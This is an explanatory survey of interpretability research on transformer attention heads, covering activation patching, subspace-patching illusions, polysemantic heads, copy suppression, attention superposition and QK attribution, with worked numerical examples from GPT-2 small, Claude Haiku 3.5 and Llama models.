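Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its token vectors instead of changing its words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared the two methods. In the name task, noise at the second occurrence of the repeated name lowered the average probability of the right answer from 0.481 to 0.129. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the noise method is very sensitive to the amount of noise. With slightly less noise than researchers originally used, a model may recover the correct answer, leaving patching nothing to restore.

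Changing words instead requires a choice about what to change, and different choices trace different information:

| New prompt, in outline | What changes | What patching can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Tom … Tom | The names, but not their arrangement | Where the model represents the names |
| John and Mary … John | The order of the first two names | Use of the names' positions |
| Mary and John … Susan | The repetition | Use of the fact that a name is repeated |

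A head that carries only the order of the names would show no effect in the first experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to find out what a component carries, and broad changes to check whether a proposed circuit is complete.

Patching between prompts of different lengths is difficult because their positions don't line up. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how language models recover from damaged input, ran into this problem with deleted words and inserted distractions. Its patching experiments therefore cover only replaced words and spelling errors that leave the number of tokens unchanged, and the results can't be assumed to hold for the other kinds of damage.

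The measure of success also matters. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small got 79.7 percent of name prompts right, well below Wang and colleagues' 99.3 percent. This is probably because Wang and colleagues checked only whether the model ranked the right name above the repeated one, whereas a stricter score would require the right name to rank above every other token too. The model hardly ever fails by the looser measure, leaving few failures to study.

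Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because different heads' contributions to it roughly add up. A head that adds 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the rest of the model has already contributed. But the logit difference can mislead in denoising experiments. The altered prompt makes the model confident in the wrong name, so a patch that only damages the model can lower that name's logit and look like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately would reveal the damage.

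### The dispute over patching part of an activation

A head's output can contain several kinds of information, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction in an activation, or a small set of directions called a *subspace*. This is meant to test a claim such as "this direction carries the name" more precisely than replacing the whole output would. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that it can also give misleading results.

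In a hypothetical activation with two entries, the first is 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later layer reads it. Later layers read the second entry, and a value of 1 there would make the model answer "Mary". On normal text, however, the second entry is always 0, so the model must get its answer from outside this activation.

A researcher patches the activation (−1, 0) from a "John" prompt along the diagonal direction, (1, 1), using the activation (1, 0) from a "Mary" prompt. The patch gives the "John" activation the same diagonal component as the "Mary" activation and leaves its perpendicular component unchanged.

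| | First entry | Second entry | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John" prompt | −1 | 0 | none |
| Whole activation patched from "Mary" | 1 | 0 | none |
| Only the diagonal patched from "Mary" | 0 | 1 | towards "Mary" |

The diagonal patch changes the answer by opening a route that the model does not normally use. It combines an entry that varies with the name but has no effect on the answer with an entry that affects the answer but never varies. This makes the direction appear to carry the name. The risk of this mistake is greatest when an algorithm searches for the direction that changes the answer most, because such combinations will score well.

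Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad. Real activations often contain parts that later layers ignore, so a direction that does carry the name may include some of those parts. The definition could therefore reject an explanation that most researchers would accept. They also attributed some of the reported illusions to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces.

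Whichever definition is right, the toy example shows that a successful subspace patch does not by itself prove that the model uses the subspace. It doesn't show how often patches mislead in this way in trained models. In this example, patching the whole activation has no effect, which exposes the problem. A researcher can also remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and check whether the patch still works, or compare the patch with patches along random directions.

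## Heads with several jobs and jobs shared by several heads

Labels such as "name mover" and "negative name mover" come from studying heads on a single kind of sentence. Using them more widely assumes that a head does the same thing on other text, and that a head is the right unit to label. Researchers have tested the first assumption by examining individual heads on ordinary text, and the second by looking for behaviours spread across several heads.

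### One head on 5,000 prompts

A 2023 test used a small transformer with four attention layers and no MLP layers. Head 4 in layer 1 had already behaved inconsistently when the model completed the documentation of Python functions. In some parts of the prompt it attended to the tokens just before the current one, and in others it acted as an induction head.

Researchers ran the model on 5,000 samples of its training text, a mixture of web pages and code, and collected about 5 million rows from the head's attention maps, one for each position. They assigned a row to a behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95 percent of its attention. The most common behaviour was attending to a few recent tokens. The next largest groups were rows with attention on the markers at the beginning and end of a text, which suggests that the head was idle, and rows that fitted none of the definitions.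 For a new line indented by three or seven spaces, about 87 percent of rows fitted no definition. In many of these, the attention seemed to go to an earlier line with deeper indentation.

The researchers then wrote prompts to bring out three of the behaviours. At the position where each behaviour appeared, they made the head attend only to the first token.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct token ranked first, before → after | Its average probability, before → after |
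|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to a deeper indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to recent tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

The same replacement at other positions made little difference. The model therefore uses the head for all three behaviours, and someone who had studied only one set of prompts would have given the head a label that doesn't fit the other two. The experiment doesn't show how often the head matters in ordinary text, because the researchers wrote the prompts specifically for it. Some of the behaviours might also be examples of one broader behaviour. For example, looking for roughly similar earlier lines could account for both induction and the attention to indentation.

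### A harmful head that turns out to help

A wider sample can also show that a head has a single job when its role in a narrow task seemed odd. Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small is one of the two negative name movers, which make the right name less likely in the indirect-object task, so it looks harmful to the model if we judge it by that task alone.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the head on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. They found that it mostly does the following:

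1. Earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. The head attends from the current position to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other tokens, including "war", more likely.

They call this *copy suppression*. It helps on ordinary text, where repeating an earlier word is often a mistake. In the indirect-object task, the right answer is a repeated word, so suppressing it hurts performance. The old label correctly described the head's effect on those prompts but didn't explain why a model would learn such a head.

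McDougall and colleagues supported this account in several ways. In one test, they sampled from the 5 percent of predictions on which replacing the head's output with its average had the most effect. These predictions accounted for half of the head's benefit to the model. In 80 percent of the sample, all three steps occurred under a fairly strict definition: a token from the text was among the model's ten leading predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

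They also examined the weights, using the output of the first MLP layer in place of the raw token embedding. In the OV table, 84.7 percent of tokens in the vocabulary are among the ten that the head suppresses most when it attends to them. For the QK circuit, they built each query from the direction that predicts a token and each key from an occurrence of a token. For 95.7 percent of tokens, the query matched the key for the same token better than the key for any other.

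That second result could have a trivial cause. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, so a head that only matches identical tokens might also pass the test. To check this, McDougall and colleagues repeated the test with queries built from the token itself instead of from its prediction. The matching token ranked much lower, which suggests that the head responds to predictions.

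### What "76.9 percent explained" means

To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression covers, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. From each attended token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit. They also kept only the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at the current position, and replaced the contributions from the rest with their averages. They then compared the model's predictions with the originals:

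```
share explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head's direct effect averaged out)
```

D is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the model's normal predictions. If replacing the head's output with its average gave a D of 0.100, and keeping only copy suppression gave 0.023, copy suppression would explain 77 percent of the head's effect. The measured share was 76.9 percent overall and 88.1 percent on the one percent of predictions where the head mattered most.

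Restricting which tokens the head could draw on preserved 95.2 percent of its effect, while restricting what it could write preserved 81.1 percent. Most of the unexplained part therefore seems to come from what the head writes.

The figure is impressive for a whole distribution of text, but the procedure keeps the head's real attention weights on the remaining tokens, so it doesn't test whether the account predicts *how strongly* the head attends. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say exactly when the head suppresses a token or by how much. When they rebuilt the queries from predicted tokens alone, they recovered less of the effect.

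Copy suppression also partly explains why removing all three name movers barely hurt the model in the indirect-object task. Once nothing predicts "Mary", the negative heads have nothing to suppress, so they stop lowering the right answer's logit. By McDougall and colleagues' measure, the two negative heads account for 39 percent of the compensation by later heads, and explaining that part requires no backup mechanism.

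### A head with three jobs

An early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 helps the model track the length of the current line, which matters in text with lines of fixed width. Researchers who studied line breaks had found that the head attends from a line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues looked at the same head over a broad range of text and found two other jobs.

| Job | From → to | Example |
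|---|---|---|
| Line width | Line break → previous line break | – |
| Years | Last three digits → first digit | In 1776, from "776" to "1" |
| Long words | Later piece → earlier piece | In "interpretability", from "ability" to "interpret" |

When Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs, the jobs formed separate clusters in all three plots. The clusters suggest, but only weakly, that the years and the long words are separate jobs, even though both involve joining the pieces of something that the tokeniser has split. The plots show the directions with the most variation, which may not be the ones that affect the attention score. Luger and colleagues would prefer to build three heads, each with one of the jobs, and check that together they reproduce the original, but they have not done so.

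Even a correct list of a head's jobs can omit the limits of a job. Luger and colleagues traced individual scores back to features and found the expected pairs, with a feature for "1" in the key and a feature for the three-digit ending in the query. When they then placed one year after another in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986, although the feature pairs had suggested that it would handle every year from 1000 to 1999. Neither the attention maps nor the features had shown this limit, so explaining why a head attended on each of several examples is evidently not enough to predict what it will do on the next one.

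A head with several jobs is called *polysemantic*, and Luger and colleagues explain how such heads differ from polysemantic neurons. A neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. If the same neuron responds to both Hebrew text and citations, later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish the two. A head can write in many directions, such as one vector for a year and a quite different one for a line width, so later layers can distinguish its jobs using its output alone. A polysemantic head may therefore not depend on other heads at all, though Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head does.

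### A head with one broad job, perhaps

Another head in the same model appeared to select answers to multiple-choice questions. Just before the model answers, the head attends to the option the model has marked as correct and copies its label.

It would be strange for a model to reserve a head for multiple-choice questions, which are such a small part of its text. None of the examples on which this head was most active was a multiple-choice question. The attention maps gave only a vague idea of what the head was doing, and its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud rather than clusters.

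The features were more informative. On multiple-choice questions, a sentiment-classification prompt and a dialogue between two speakers, the head seemed to attend from a position where the model is about to produce some content to one where that content has been marked as relevant. The OV circuit then copied what was there. But the head relied on entirely different features in each kind of text, so it could have either one general job or many specific jobs with a similar form.

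Luger and colleagues therefore examined how the head's key weights transform the feature for "correct answer". After the transformation, several other features for relevant content were close to it, although they point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, so the head apparently treats them as alike. When they ran the same check on the years job of the line-width head, they found only other features for years.

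Their best guess is that the head has one job, but they are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test. The second problem is serious because "copies relevant content" excludes very little and would fit many heads, including some with several jobs. The number of jobs a head has depends partly on how general a description we accept, so a count means little unless the description is specific enough to fail on some texts.

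### A two-head solution mistaken for superposition

One job may also need several heads. *Attention superposition* is the hypothesis that a model spreads one attention behaviour over several heads, each of which also serves other behaviours. The idea comes from work on neurons, where a layer can represent more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. If attention layers do something similar, the attention map of any single head shows only part of the behaviour, mixed with parts of others.

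Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) reported an apparent example of heads sharing jobs in small one-layer models. The training data contained skip-trigrams that all began with the same token but whose final token depended on the current one, like "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A single head can't learn both without errors such as "keep in bay". When the data contained more of these conflicting patterns than the model had heads, the model encoded each pattern in at least two heads, which the note described as superposition.

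Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explained how a simpler model with two heads solves the task. Two heads turn out to be enough for a large number of such patterns, with no errors at all. Applied to the two phrases, the method works like this:

1. Head A always attends from the current token to itself, and predicts the ending that would be right if "keep" had occurred. At "in" it raises "mind", and at "at" it raises "bay".
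2. Head B attends to "keep" if the text contains it, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of head A.

| Text so far | Current token | Head A | Head B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "keep" | in | +4 to "mind" | 0 | +4 to "mind" |
| Contains "keep" | at | +4 to "bay" | 0 | +4 to "bay" |
| No "keep" | in | +4 to "mind" | −4 to "mind" | 0 |

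Each head would be misleading if studied alone. Head A seems to predict "mind" after every "in", and head B attends to "keep" exactly when its output contributes nothing. Together, they predict "mind" only if "keep" has appeared. Models trained on the task don't separate the two roles so neatly, and each head handles some of the patterns.

After this, Anthropic was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description. In the original argument, every skip-trigram counted as a separate job, so there were far more jobs than heads. If we instead count "predict the ending" and "cancel that prediction unless 'keep' is present", there are two jobs for two heads, and nothing has to overlap. A researcher who can't find a job for each head may have started from the wrong list of jobs.

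Head B works because "keep" gets more weight than the current token in the softmax. Luger and colleagues want to know how often real heads use this kind of priority rule. Their analysis considers one pair of tokens at a time, so it could not detect such a rule.

The later paper *Gated Attention Blocks* trains a modified attention layer on similar toy skip-trigram data and reports that the layer assigns each representation to a single head. This is a useful check of the method, but the doubt about whether the original solution was superposition also applies here.

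In January 2024, Anthropic described another toy model in which the overlap is harder to dispute. The researchers created five attention behaviours, each with its own randomly generated attention patterns and OV weights, and trained a model to reproduce their combined output using only two heads. Training could change only how the five behaviours were mixed into the two heads. The trained model placed the behaviours in a regular geometric arrangement, much like the one that overlapping features form in toy models of neurons. This arrangement tended to appear only when most entries of the OV weights were zero. The result shows that attention superposition is possible, but the researchers chose the number of behaviours and supplied the attention patterns. A language model has to compute its patterns from queries and keys, and nobody knows how many behaviours it has.

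### Features that can draw on several heads

One way to look for shared behaviours in a language model is to train a second model that may combine heads freely, and then see what happens when it may not. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, an informal note that Anthropic published in April 2025, did this with *multi-token transcoders*. A multi-token transcoder learns to reproduce the output of an attention layer using a large set of features, and each feature works in three steps:

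1. An encoder computes how active the feature is at each earlier position.
2. The feature moves this activity to the current position, using its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention maps.
3. A decoder turns the result into a vector.

In symbols, if the feature has activity f_j at position j and gives head h the loading w_h, the activity that arrives at position i is

```
Σ_j (Σ_h w_h a^h_ij) f_j
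```

Suppose a feature has an activity of 3 at "Cats" and loadings of 0.6 and 0.4 on two heads, and those heads give "Cats" attention weights of 0.5 and 0.2. The combined weight is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38, so the activity that reaches the attending token is 3 × 0.38 = 1.14. Loadings can also be negative, and some features subtract attention to the previous token from attention to the current one.

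Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer. Many of the features were easy to understand, including one that attends to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Induction features loaded mainly on the heads already known to do induction, which is a good sign that the loadings reflect something real.

They then trained a version in which every feature had to use a single head. This version usually needed 2 to 4 times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. Jermyn and colleagues call this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

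Moderate confidence seems right, because a less interesting kind of sharing could produce the same numbers. Suppose three heads all attend to recent tokens, each over a slightly different distance. A free feature can combine the three maps, but the restricted version may need one feature per head, or three times as many, even though anyone looking at the three heads could see what each one does.

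Jermyn and colleagues also found signs of sharing between layers. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together and compared it with two trained on the layers separately. At the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features, which they regard as significant evidence that attention behaviours extend over several layers. But the residual stream carries information from layer to layer, so the values in layers 4 and 10 will often contain the same facts about the text. A joint autoencoder can save features by representing these facts once, even if no attention behaviour extends over both layers.

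### Replacing heads with thousands of smaller ones

Multi-token transcoders reuse the original attention maps, so they can't reveal a division of work that those maps hide. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the whole attention layer with Low-Rank Sparse Attention, which consists of thousands of small heads that compute their own attention maps. Each head's value has only one entry, so the head can write in only one direction. At any position, only the most active heads contribute. The heads are trained so that the sum of their outputs matches the output of the original layer.

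| Model | Original heads per layer | Small heads per layer | Small heads active at a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 |

To save parameters, the small heads share queries and keys in groups of 64 or 128.

The replacement showed many known behaviours, including induction, copy suppression and attention sinks, and some that would be hard to see in a whole head. When Llama-3.1-8B computes 36 + 62, three small heads move information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, and 36 is the only number that meets all three conditions.

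He et al. estimate that about 25 percent of the small heads correspond to behaviour spread over several original heads. For example, one small head in Pythia-160M performs induction for the word "you", and two of the original heads share this work almost equally. They count this as attention superposition, which they define as one behaviour occupying several heads and one head containing several behaviours. But both original heads are induction heads, so someone inspecting either one would have a good idea of what it does and would miss only that the other helps.

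He and colleagues also cite polysemantic heads as evidence that heads share jobs, such as those that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also copy words and handle acronyms. But Luger and colleagues point out that a head can do several jobs without sharing any of them with other heads. The large number of heads without a clear pattern is also weak evidence, since a head may look confusing only because it matches features that are not visible in the tokens.

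The thousands of small heads don't mean that a layer has thousands of jobs. Each small head can write in only one direction, so the replacement has to split any broader behaviour into pieces. In Pythia-160M, the replacement has separate heads for induction on surnames, on abbreviations and on words after "and" or "with", while an ordinary induction head handles all of them. Luger and colleagues raise the same objection to multi-token transcoders and to sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs. If the answer-selection head has one broad job, each of these methods would split that job into many.

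### One query component in several heads

These methods all train a substitute for the attention layer, and the substitute may divide the work differently than the model does. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this by splitting the model's own weight matrices. Most of the resulting components in the attention layers have some weight in every head. That alone is weak evidence that heads share jobs, since a component could have weight in a head without affecting what the head does, so they also worked out how the components combine to produce attention scores.

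A query component c has one direction v_c, which it reads from the residual stream, and a separate vector u_c for each head, which it adds to that head's query. Key components work in the same way. Leaving out the division by √d, the score in head h is a sum over all pairs of a query component c and a key component k:

```
score_ij = Σ_c Σ_k (v_c · x_i) (u_c · R u_k) (v_k · x_j)
```

The first bracket measures how strongly the query component is active at the current position, and the last measures how strongly the key component is active at the attended position. The middle bracket measures how strongly the two components interact in this head. R is the rotation from the rotary embeddings, so the interaction also depends on the distance between the tokens. If the activities are 2 and 3, and the interaction at a distance of one token is 0.5 in one head and 0.1 in another, the pair adds 3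 to the first head's score and 0.6 to the second's. Because v_c is the same for all heads, a single property of the text can influence attention in several heads at once.

Layer 1 uses 15 query components and 48 key components. In most of the layer's heads, one pair of query and key components interacts strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones. By the usual test, only head 1 in this layer is a previous-token head, with about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token, but the weights suggest that the same mechanism also operates in other heads.

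Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by removing the query component. Attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query component made no visible difference. The experiment is the most direct evidence that a single mechanism in a language model can control several heads, because it changed the model's weights.

The query component is active on 96.7 percent of tokens and the key component on 99.8 percent, so each contributes much the same vector whatever the text is about. The rotary embeddings turn these vectors into a preference for certain distances, much as they do with a key bias. It is not very surprising that several heads share such a preference, and a behaviour that depends on the content of the text would be a harder test.

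Heads in this layer often share pairs, but the other pairs vary more across heads. The same query component also interacts with a key component for punctuation and line breaks, which is active on 16 percent of tokens. This pair directs attention to recent boundaries in some heads and to more distant ones in others. The pair that detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is" works mostly in one head, and another head contributes slightly.

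The heads also seem to overlap more in where they attend than in what they move. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts of the residual stream that the heads read through their OV circuits. Heads that attend to recent tokens mostly read different parts, although the evidence is weak. If that is correct, these heads attend to the same positions to collect different information, perhaps because one head can't read all of it.

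The decomposition is imperfect. With all its components, the model's loss is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Keeping only the components that the method marks as important on each text raises the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, about the original model's loss after a tenth of its training. A short search for a harmful way to remove the unimportant components found one that changed the predictions moderately, and a longer search found one that ruined them. The selected components therefore leave out some of the model's computation.

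### Whether any of this counts as attention superposition

*Progress on Attention* reports becoming more confident that attention superposition exists. A year later, Luger and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that they suspect it occurs but have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". Several people worked on both publications. The two statements are compatible because a statistical comparison can make a hypothesis more likely without identifying a single case.

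The disagreement with He and colleagues is mostly about what would count as a case. For Luger and colleagues, it would be a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when a few heads are viewed together. They exclude the heads that handle line breaks because each makes sense alone, even though they cooperate on a complex task. Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term for layers that spread computations over fewer heads than there are computations, and don't claim to have shown that this happens.

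| Evidence | Do several heads share a behaviour? | Is it hidden in each single head? | More behaviours than heads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token transcoders | Probably | Not shown | Not shown |
| Small head for "you" | Yes, in the replacement | No | Not shown |
| Recent-token component | Yes, confirmed by removal | No | Not shown |

None of these results meets either of the stricter definitions, but they do support the weaker claim that behaviours can span several heads. Reading heads one at a time can therefore mislead. In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, "previous-token head" fairly describes where head 1 attends. But removing that head to find out what the model does with information about recent tokens would leave several other heads still attending to those tokens. The result would understate the behaviour's importance, even if no other head changed what it was doing in response.

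## Explaining attention scores by the features that produce them

Claude Haiku 3.5 completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and some of its heads attend from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally". They could be attending to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt" earlier, because it is a first name, or because it is the name of a relative, and the attention map would be the same in all three cases. Patching the key at "Sally" could confirm that something in the key attracts attention, but the key combines many properties. Researchers identify which properties produce the score by splitting queries and keys into parts and calculating what each part contributes.

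### Splitting a score into pairs of features

If the residual streams at two positions are each a sum of parts, the attention score between them is the sum of the scores of all pairs of parts. Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition *QK attribution*. They get the parts from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at each layer. If feature a has the direction g_a and the activity f_a(i) at position i, the stream is

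```
x_i = Σ_a f_a(i) g_a + b + e_i
```

where b is a constant vector, the bias, and e_i is the error, which is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Substituting this into the formula for the score gives

```
score_ij = Σ_a Σ_c f_a(i) f_c(j) (g_aᵀ W_QK g_c) / √d
           + terms that involve a bias or an error
```

The bracket depends only on the weights and measures how strongly a pair of features raises the attention score in this head, or lowers it if the bracket is negative. The researcher sorts the terms by size to find the pairs with the largest terms.

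Suppose a model is about to complete "… Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary", and a head attends from the second "Mary" to "Sue". Two features are active on the query side and two on the key side, with the activities shown in the table. The interaction is the bracket divided by √d.

| Query feature | Key feature | Interaction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | Token after "Mary" (3) | 0.8 | 4.8 |
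| "Mary" (2) | Name of an aunt or uncle (2) | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle (1) | Token after "Mary" (3) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle (1) | Name of an aunt or uncle (2) | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The four pairs contribute 7.3. If the bias and error terms add 0.8, the score is 8.1, and most of it comes from two separate matches.

The numbers are invented, but Kamath and colleagues found this pattern on such a prompt in Haiku, with two strong matches and only weak cross terms. A head that compared one query direction with one key direction could not produce it, because each interaction would be the product of one number for the query feature and one for the key feature. Two strong matches would then require at least one strong cross term. Kamath and colleagues also found that the query-side bias interacted with general name features on the key side, which suggests that these heads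 tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

### Aunt Sally

QK attribution applies to one head and one pair of positions, so the researcher first has to know which heads to examine. Anthropic's earlier diagrams of Haiku's computation showed how features influence later features, but they treated the attention maps as fixed. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, they showed a strong connection from "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", which leaves out why the model attended to that name. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate how much of each connection every head carries:

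```
loading of head h = f_s(j) f_t(i) (g_tᵀ W_OV^h g_s) a^h_ij
```

Here s is the earlier feature at the attended position and t is the later feature at the current position. A head has a high loading if it attends strongly and its OV circuit turns s into t.

In the heads with high loadings between "Sally" and the second "Aunt", two kinds of key features drove the score, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads and changed the activity of the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", a technique called *steering*. They made the change only in the QK circuits, so the heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it. Removing the features ended the induction, and the model predicted generic names for aunts instead. These answers were still sensible, which suggests that the intervention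 had not simply damaged the model.

Steering required so many heads partly because of self-repair, in which other heads compensate for a change. When the attention of all the other heads was frozen, steering fewer than half as many heads had the same effect.

The first step of the induction also differed from the textbook version, in which a head attends to the previous token regardless of what that token is. In the heads that recorded at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt", the attention scores came mainly from a match between "first name" in the query and "title before a name" in the key. Matching these features alone would not identify which title belonged to "Sally" in a text with several titled names. Position probably matters too, but Kamath and colleagues left it out of this analysis.

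### Correct answers and false statements

In the multiple-choice example, Haiku is asked in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A to C, and answers "B". Kamath and colleagues had suspected that the model marks 1945 with a "correct answer" feature, which then attracts attention from the final position. The attributions confirmed this, showing the feature on the key side, where it interacts with the query bias and with a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The heads therefore favour correct answers at all times, and more strongly when the model is about to answer such a question.

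They tested the mechanism by reducing the "correct answer" feature at option B, and in some runs also adding it at A or C. They took the resulting changes in the model's answer as confirmation. It remained unclear how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct, because the inputs from other positions were hidden in error terms.

The method also works on heads that transform what they copy. Haiku completes the French sentence for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". The heads responsible matched "opposite" features in the query with "adjective" features in the key. Suppressing the "opposite" features led the model to produce synonyms of "small", such as "faible".

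In a third case, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues found two groups of heads, which they call concordance and discordance heads. Concordance heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two fitted together, and discordance heads did so if they clashed. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the score in the concordance heads and lowered it in the discordance heads, and "red" and "banana" did the reverse. Contrary to expectations, the team found no clear evidence that the model first recalls the right colour and then compares it with the one given.

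Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries moved their attention as predicted and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of even a single head could reverse the answer, although this doesn't show that the model normally relies on just one head.

The same heads also responded to whether 18 + 5 = 23 was correct. Again there was no sign that the model calculated the sum first. The query had a feature for numbers five apart, which raised the concordance heads' score when the second number was 5 and lowered it when it was 6. The model could still be calculating the sum in a part of the stream that the autoencoder failed to capture. But the eigenvalues of W_QK, which don't depend on the autoencoder, also support the distinction between the two kinds of heads. They are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance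 heads. As in Elhage and colleagues' test for induction heads, positive eigenvalues suggest that a head matches like with like.

### Matching by sound

Attribution can also reveal a match that is not visible in the tokens. Luger and colleagues found a head in Haiku with some ordinary induction behaviour, but on one poem it attended most strongly from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The word "gleam" had not occurred before, so the head could not have been copying what followed an earlier occurrence, as in ordinary induction.

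The pair of features that contributed most to the attention score was an "ea" sound at the end of a line, in the query, and a line break after an "ee" sound, in the key. The head was attending to the position just after an earlier rhyme. Matching on rhyme is unusual for an induction head, but the head otherwise worked like any other, with an OV circuit that turned "the current token is a line break" into "say a line break".

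Luger and colleagues describe other heads that match words across languages, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and the first items of two lists. They call this *fuzzy* induction. A survey using the standard induction score would miss much of it, because that score counts only repeated tokens. The match is fuzzy only at the level of tokens, since the features of the two sounds match as specifically as those of two copies of "Mary".

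### Comparing matched and mismatched keys

QK attribution needs a trained autoencoder, and a property that the autoencoder has missed can't appear in the list. Lee and colleagues avoid this by choosing a property in advance and looking for the directions in which a head's queries and keys represent it. Their method, *contrastive covariance*, has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of a query and a key that match on the property, such as a question about fruit and the word "apple".
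2. Collect pairs that do not match but are otherwise as similar as possible.
3. For each pair, multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key. Average the resulting tables within each set, and subtract the second average from the first.
4. Apply a *singular value decomposition* to the difference. This writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which has one query direction, one key direction and a strength.

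Suppose the query for fruit is (2, 1), the fruit keys average (3, 1) and the other keys average (−1, 1). The rows below stand for the entries of the query and the columns for the entries of the key:

```
matched        mismatched       difference
6   2           −2   2            8   0
3   1           −1   1            4   0
```

The second key entry is the same in both sets, so it cancels. The difference has one piece, with query direction (2, 1) and key direction (1, 0), so this head distinguishes fruit by the first entry of its keys.

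Lee and colleagues estimate how many dimensions the property takes up by counting the pieces needed to cover 99 percent of the difference, measured by the sum of its squared entries. This estimate depends somewhat on the head's arbitrary coordinates, which can make a small piece look large.

They first tried the method on a task with a known answer. A single trained head had to pick one of 16 items using two hidden variables that they had planted in the query and the items. The method recovered the right number of dimensions for both variables as long as the head had room for both. When the head had to fit two 5-dimensional variables into queries with only 8 entries, it mixed the variables, and the method no longer recovered their sizes. Such heads were still 99 percent accurate on the version of the task with discrete variables, so the method can fail on a head that performs its task very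 well.

### Lists, boxes and random subspaces

In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, Lee and colleagues studied heads that pick out items of a requested category from a list. For each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, the difference had a single piece. The method almost guarantees this result, so it is weak evidence about the head. If every query asks for fruit and the queries don't vary along with the keys, the difference is the average query multiplied by the gap between the average keys, as in the example above, and this product always has one piece.

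The intervention is more informative. In each of 1,000 lists, the researchers swapped the components of a requested item's key and the key of an item from another category along the five directions. Attention moved from the requested item towards the other item, much more than when they swapped components along five random directions. Some attention stayed on the requested item, so the head also uses properties outside these directions.

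The researchers repeated the experiment with prompts that place nine objects in lettered boxes and then ask, for example, which box the jam is in. Earlier work had found that models can answer by the object's position in the list or by its identity. Nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30 percent of the time. The researchers isolated identity by changing only the object in the question and comparing the keys of the two boxes. They isolated order by shuffling the list while keeping the same objects and question.

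| Property | Dimensions | Effect of swapping it between two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Order in the list | Usually 2 or 3 | Moves some of the attention |
| Identity of the object | Usually 9 or 10 | Moves some of the attention |
| Both | – | Moves most of the attention |
| Random directions, same number | – | Negligible |

The random directions control for the possibility that replacing any part of a key would move attention. This control is useful but easy to beat. A key in this model has 128 entries, so five random directions contain on average only about 4 percent of the squared difference between two keys. Any method that picks the directions in which keys differ most would probably do better. Lee and colleagues found that the order of the boxes was visible, without their method, in the few directions along which queries and keys vary most. Those directions, or directions found for an unrelated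 property, would be a harder comparison. In the toy model, the control had the opposite problem. When the planted variables nearly filled the key, swapping random directions also moved a lot of attention, because it replaced almost the whole key.

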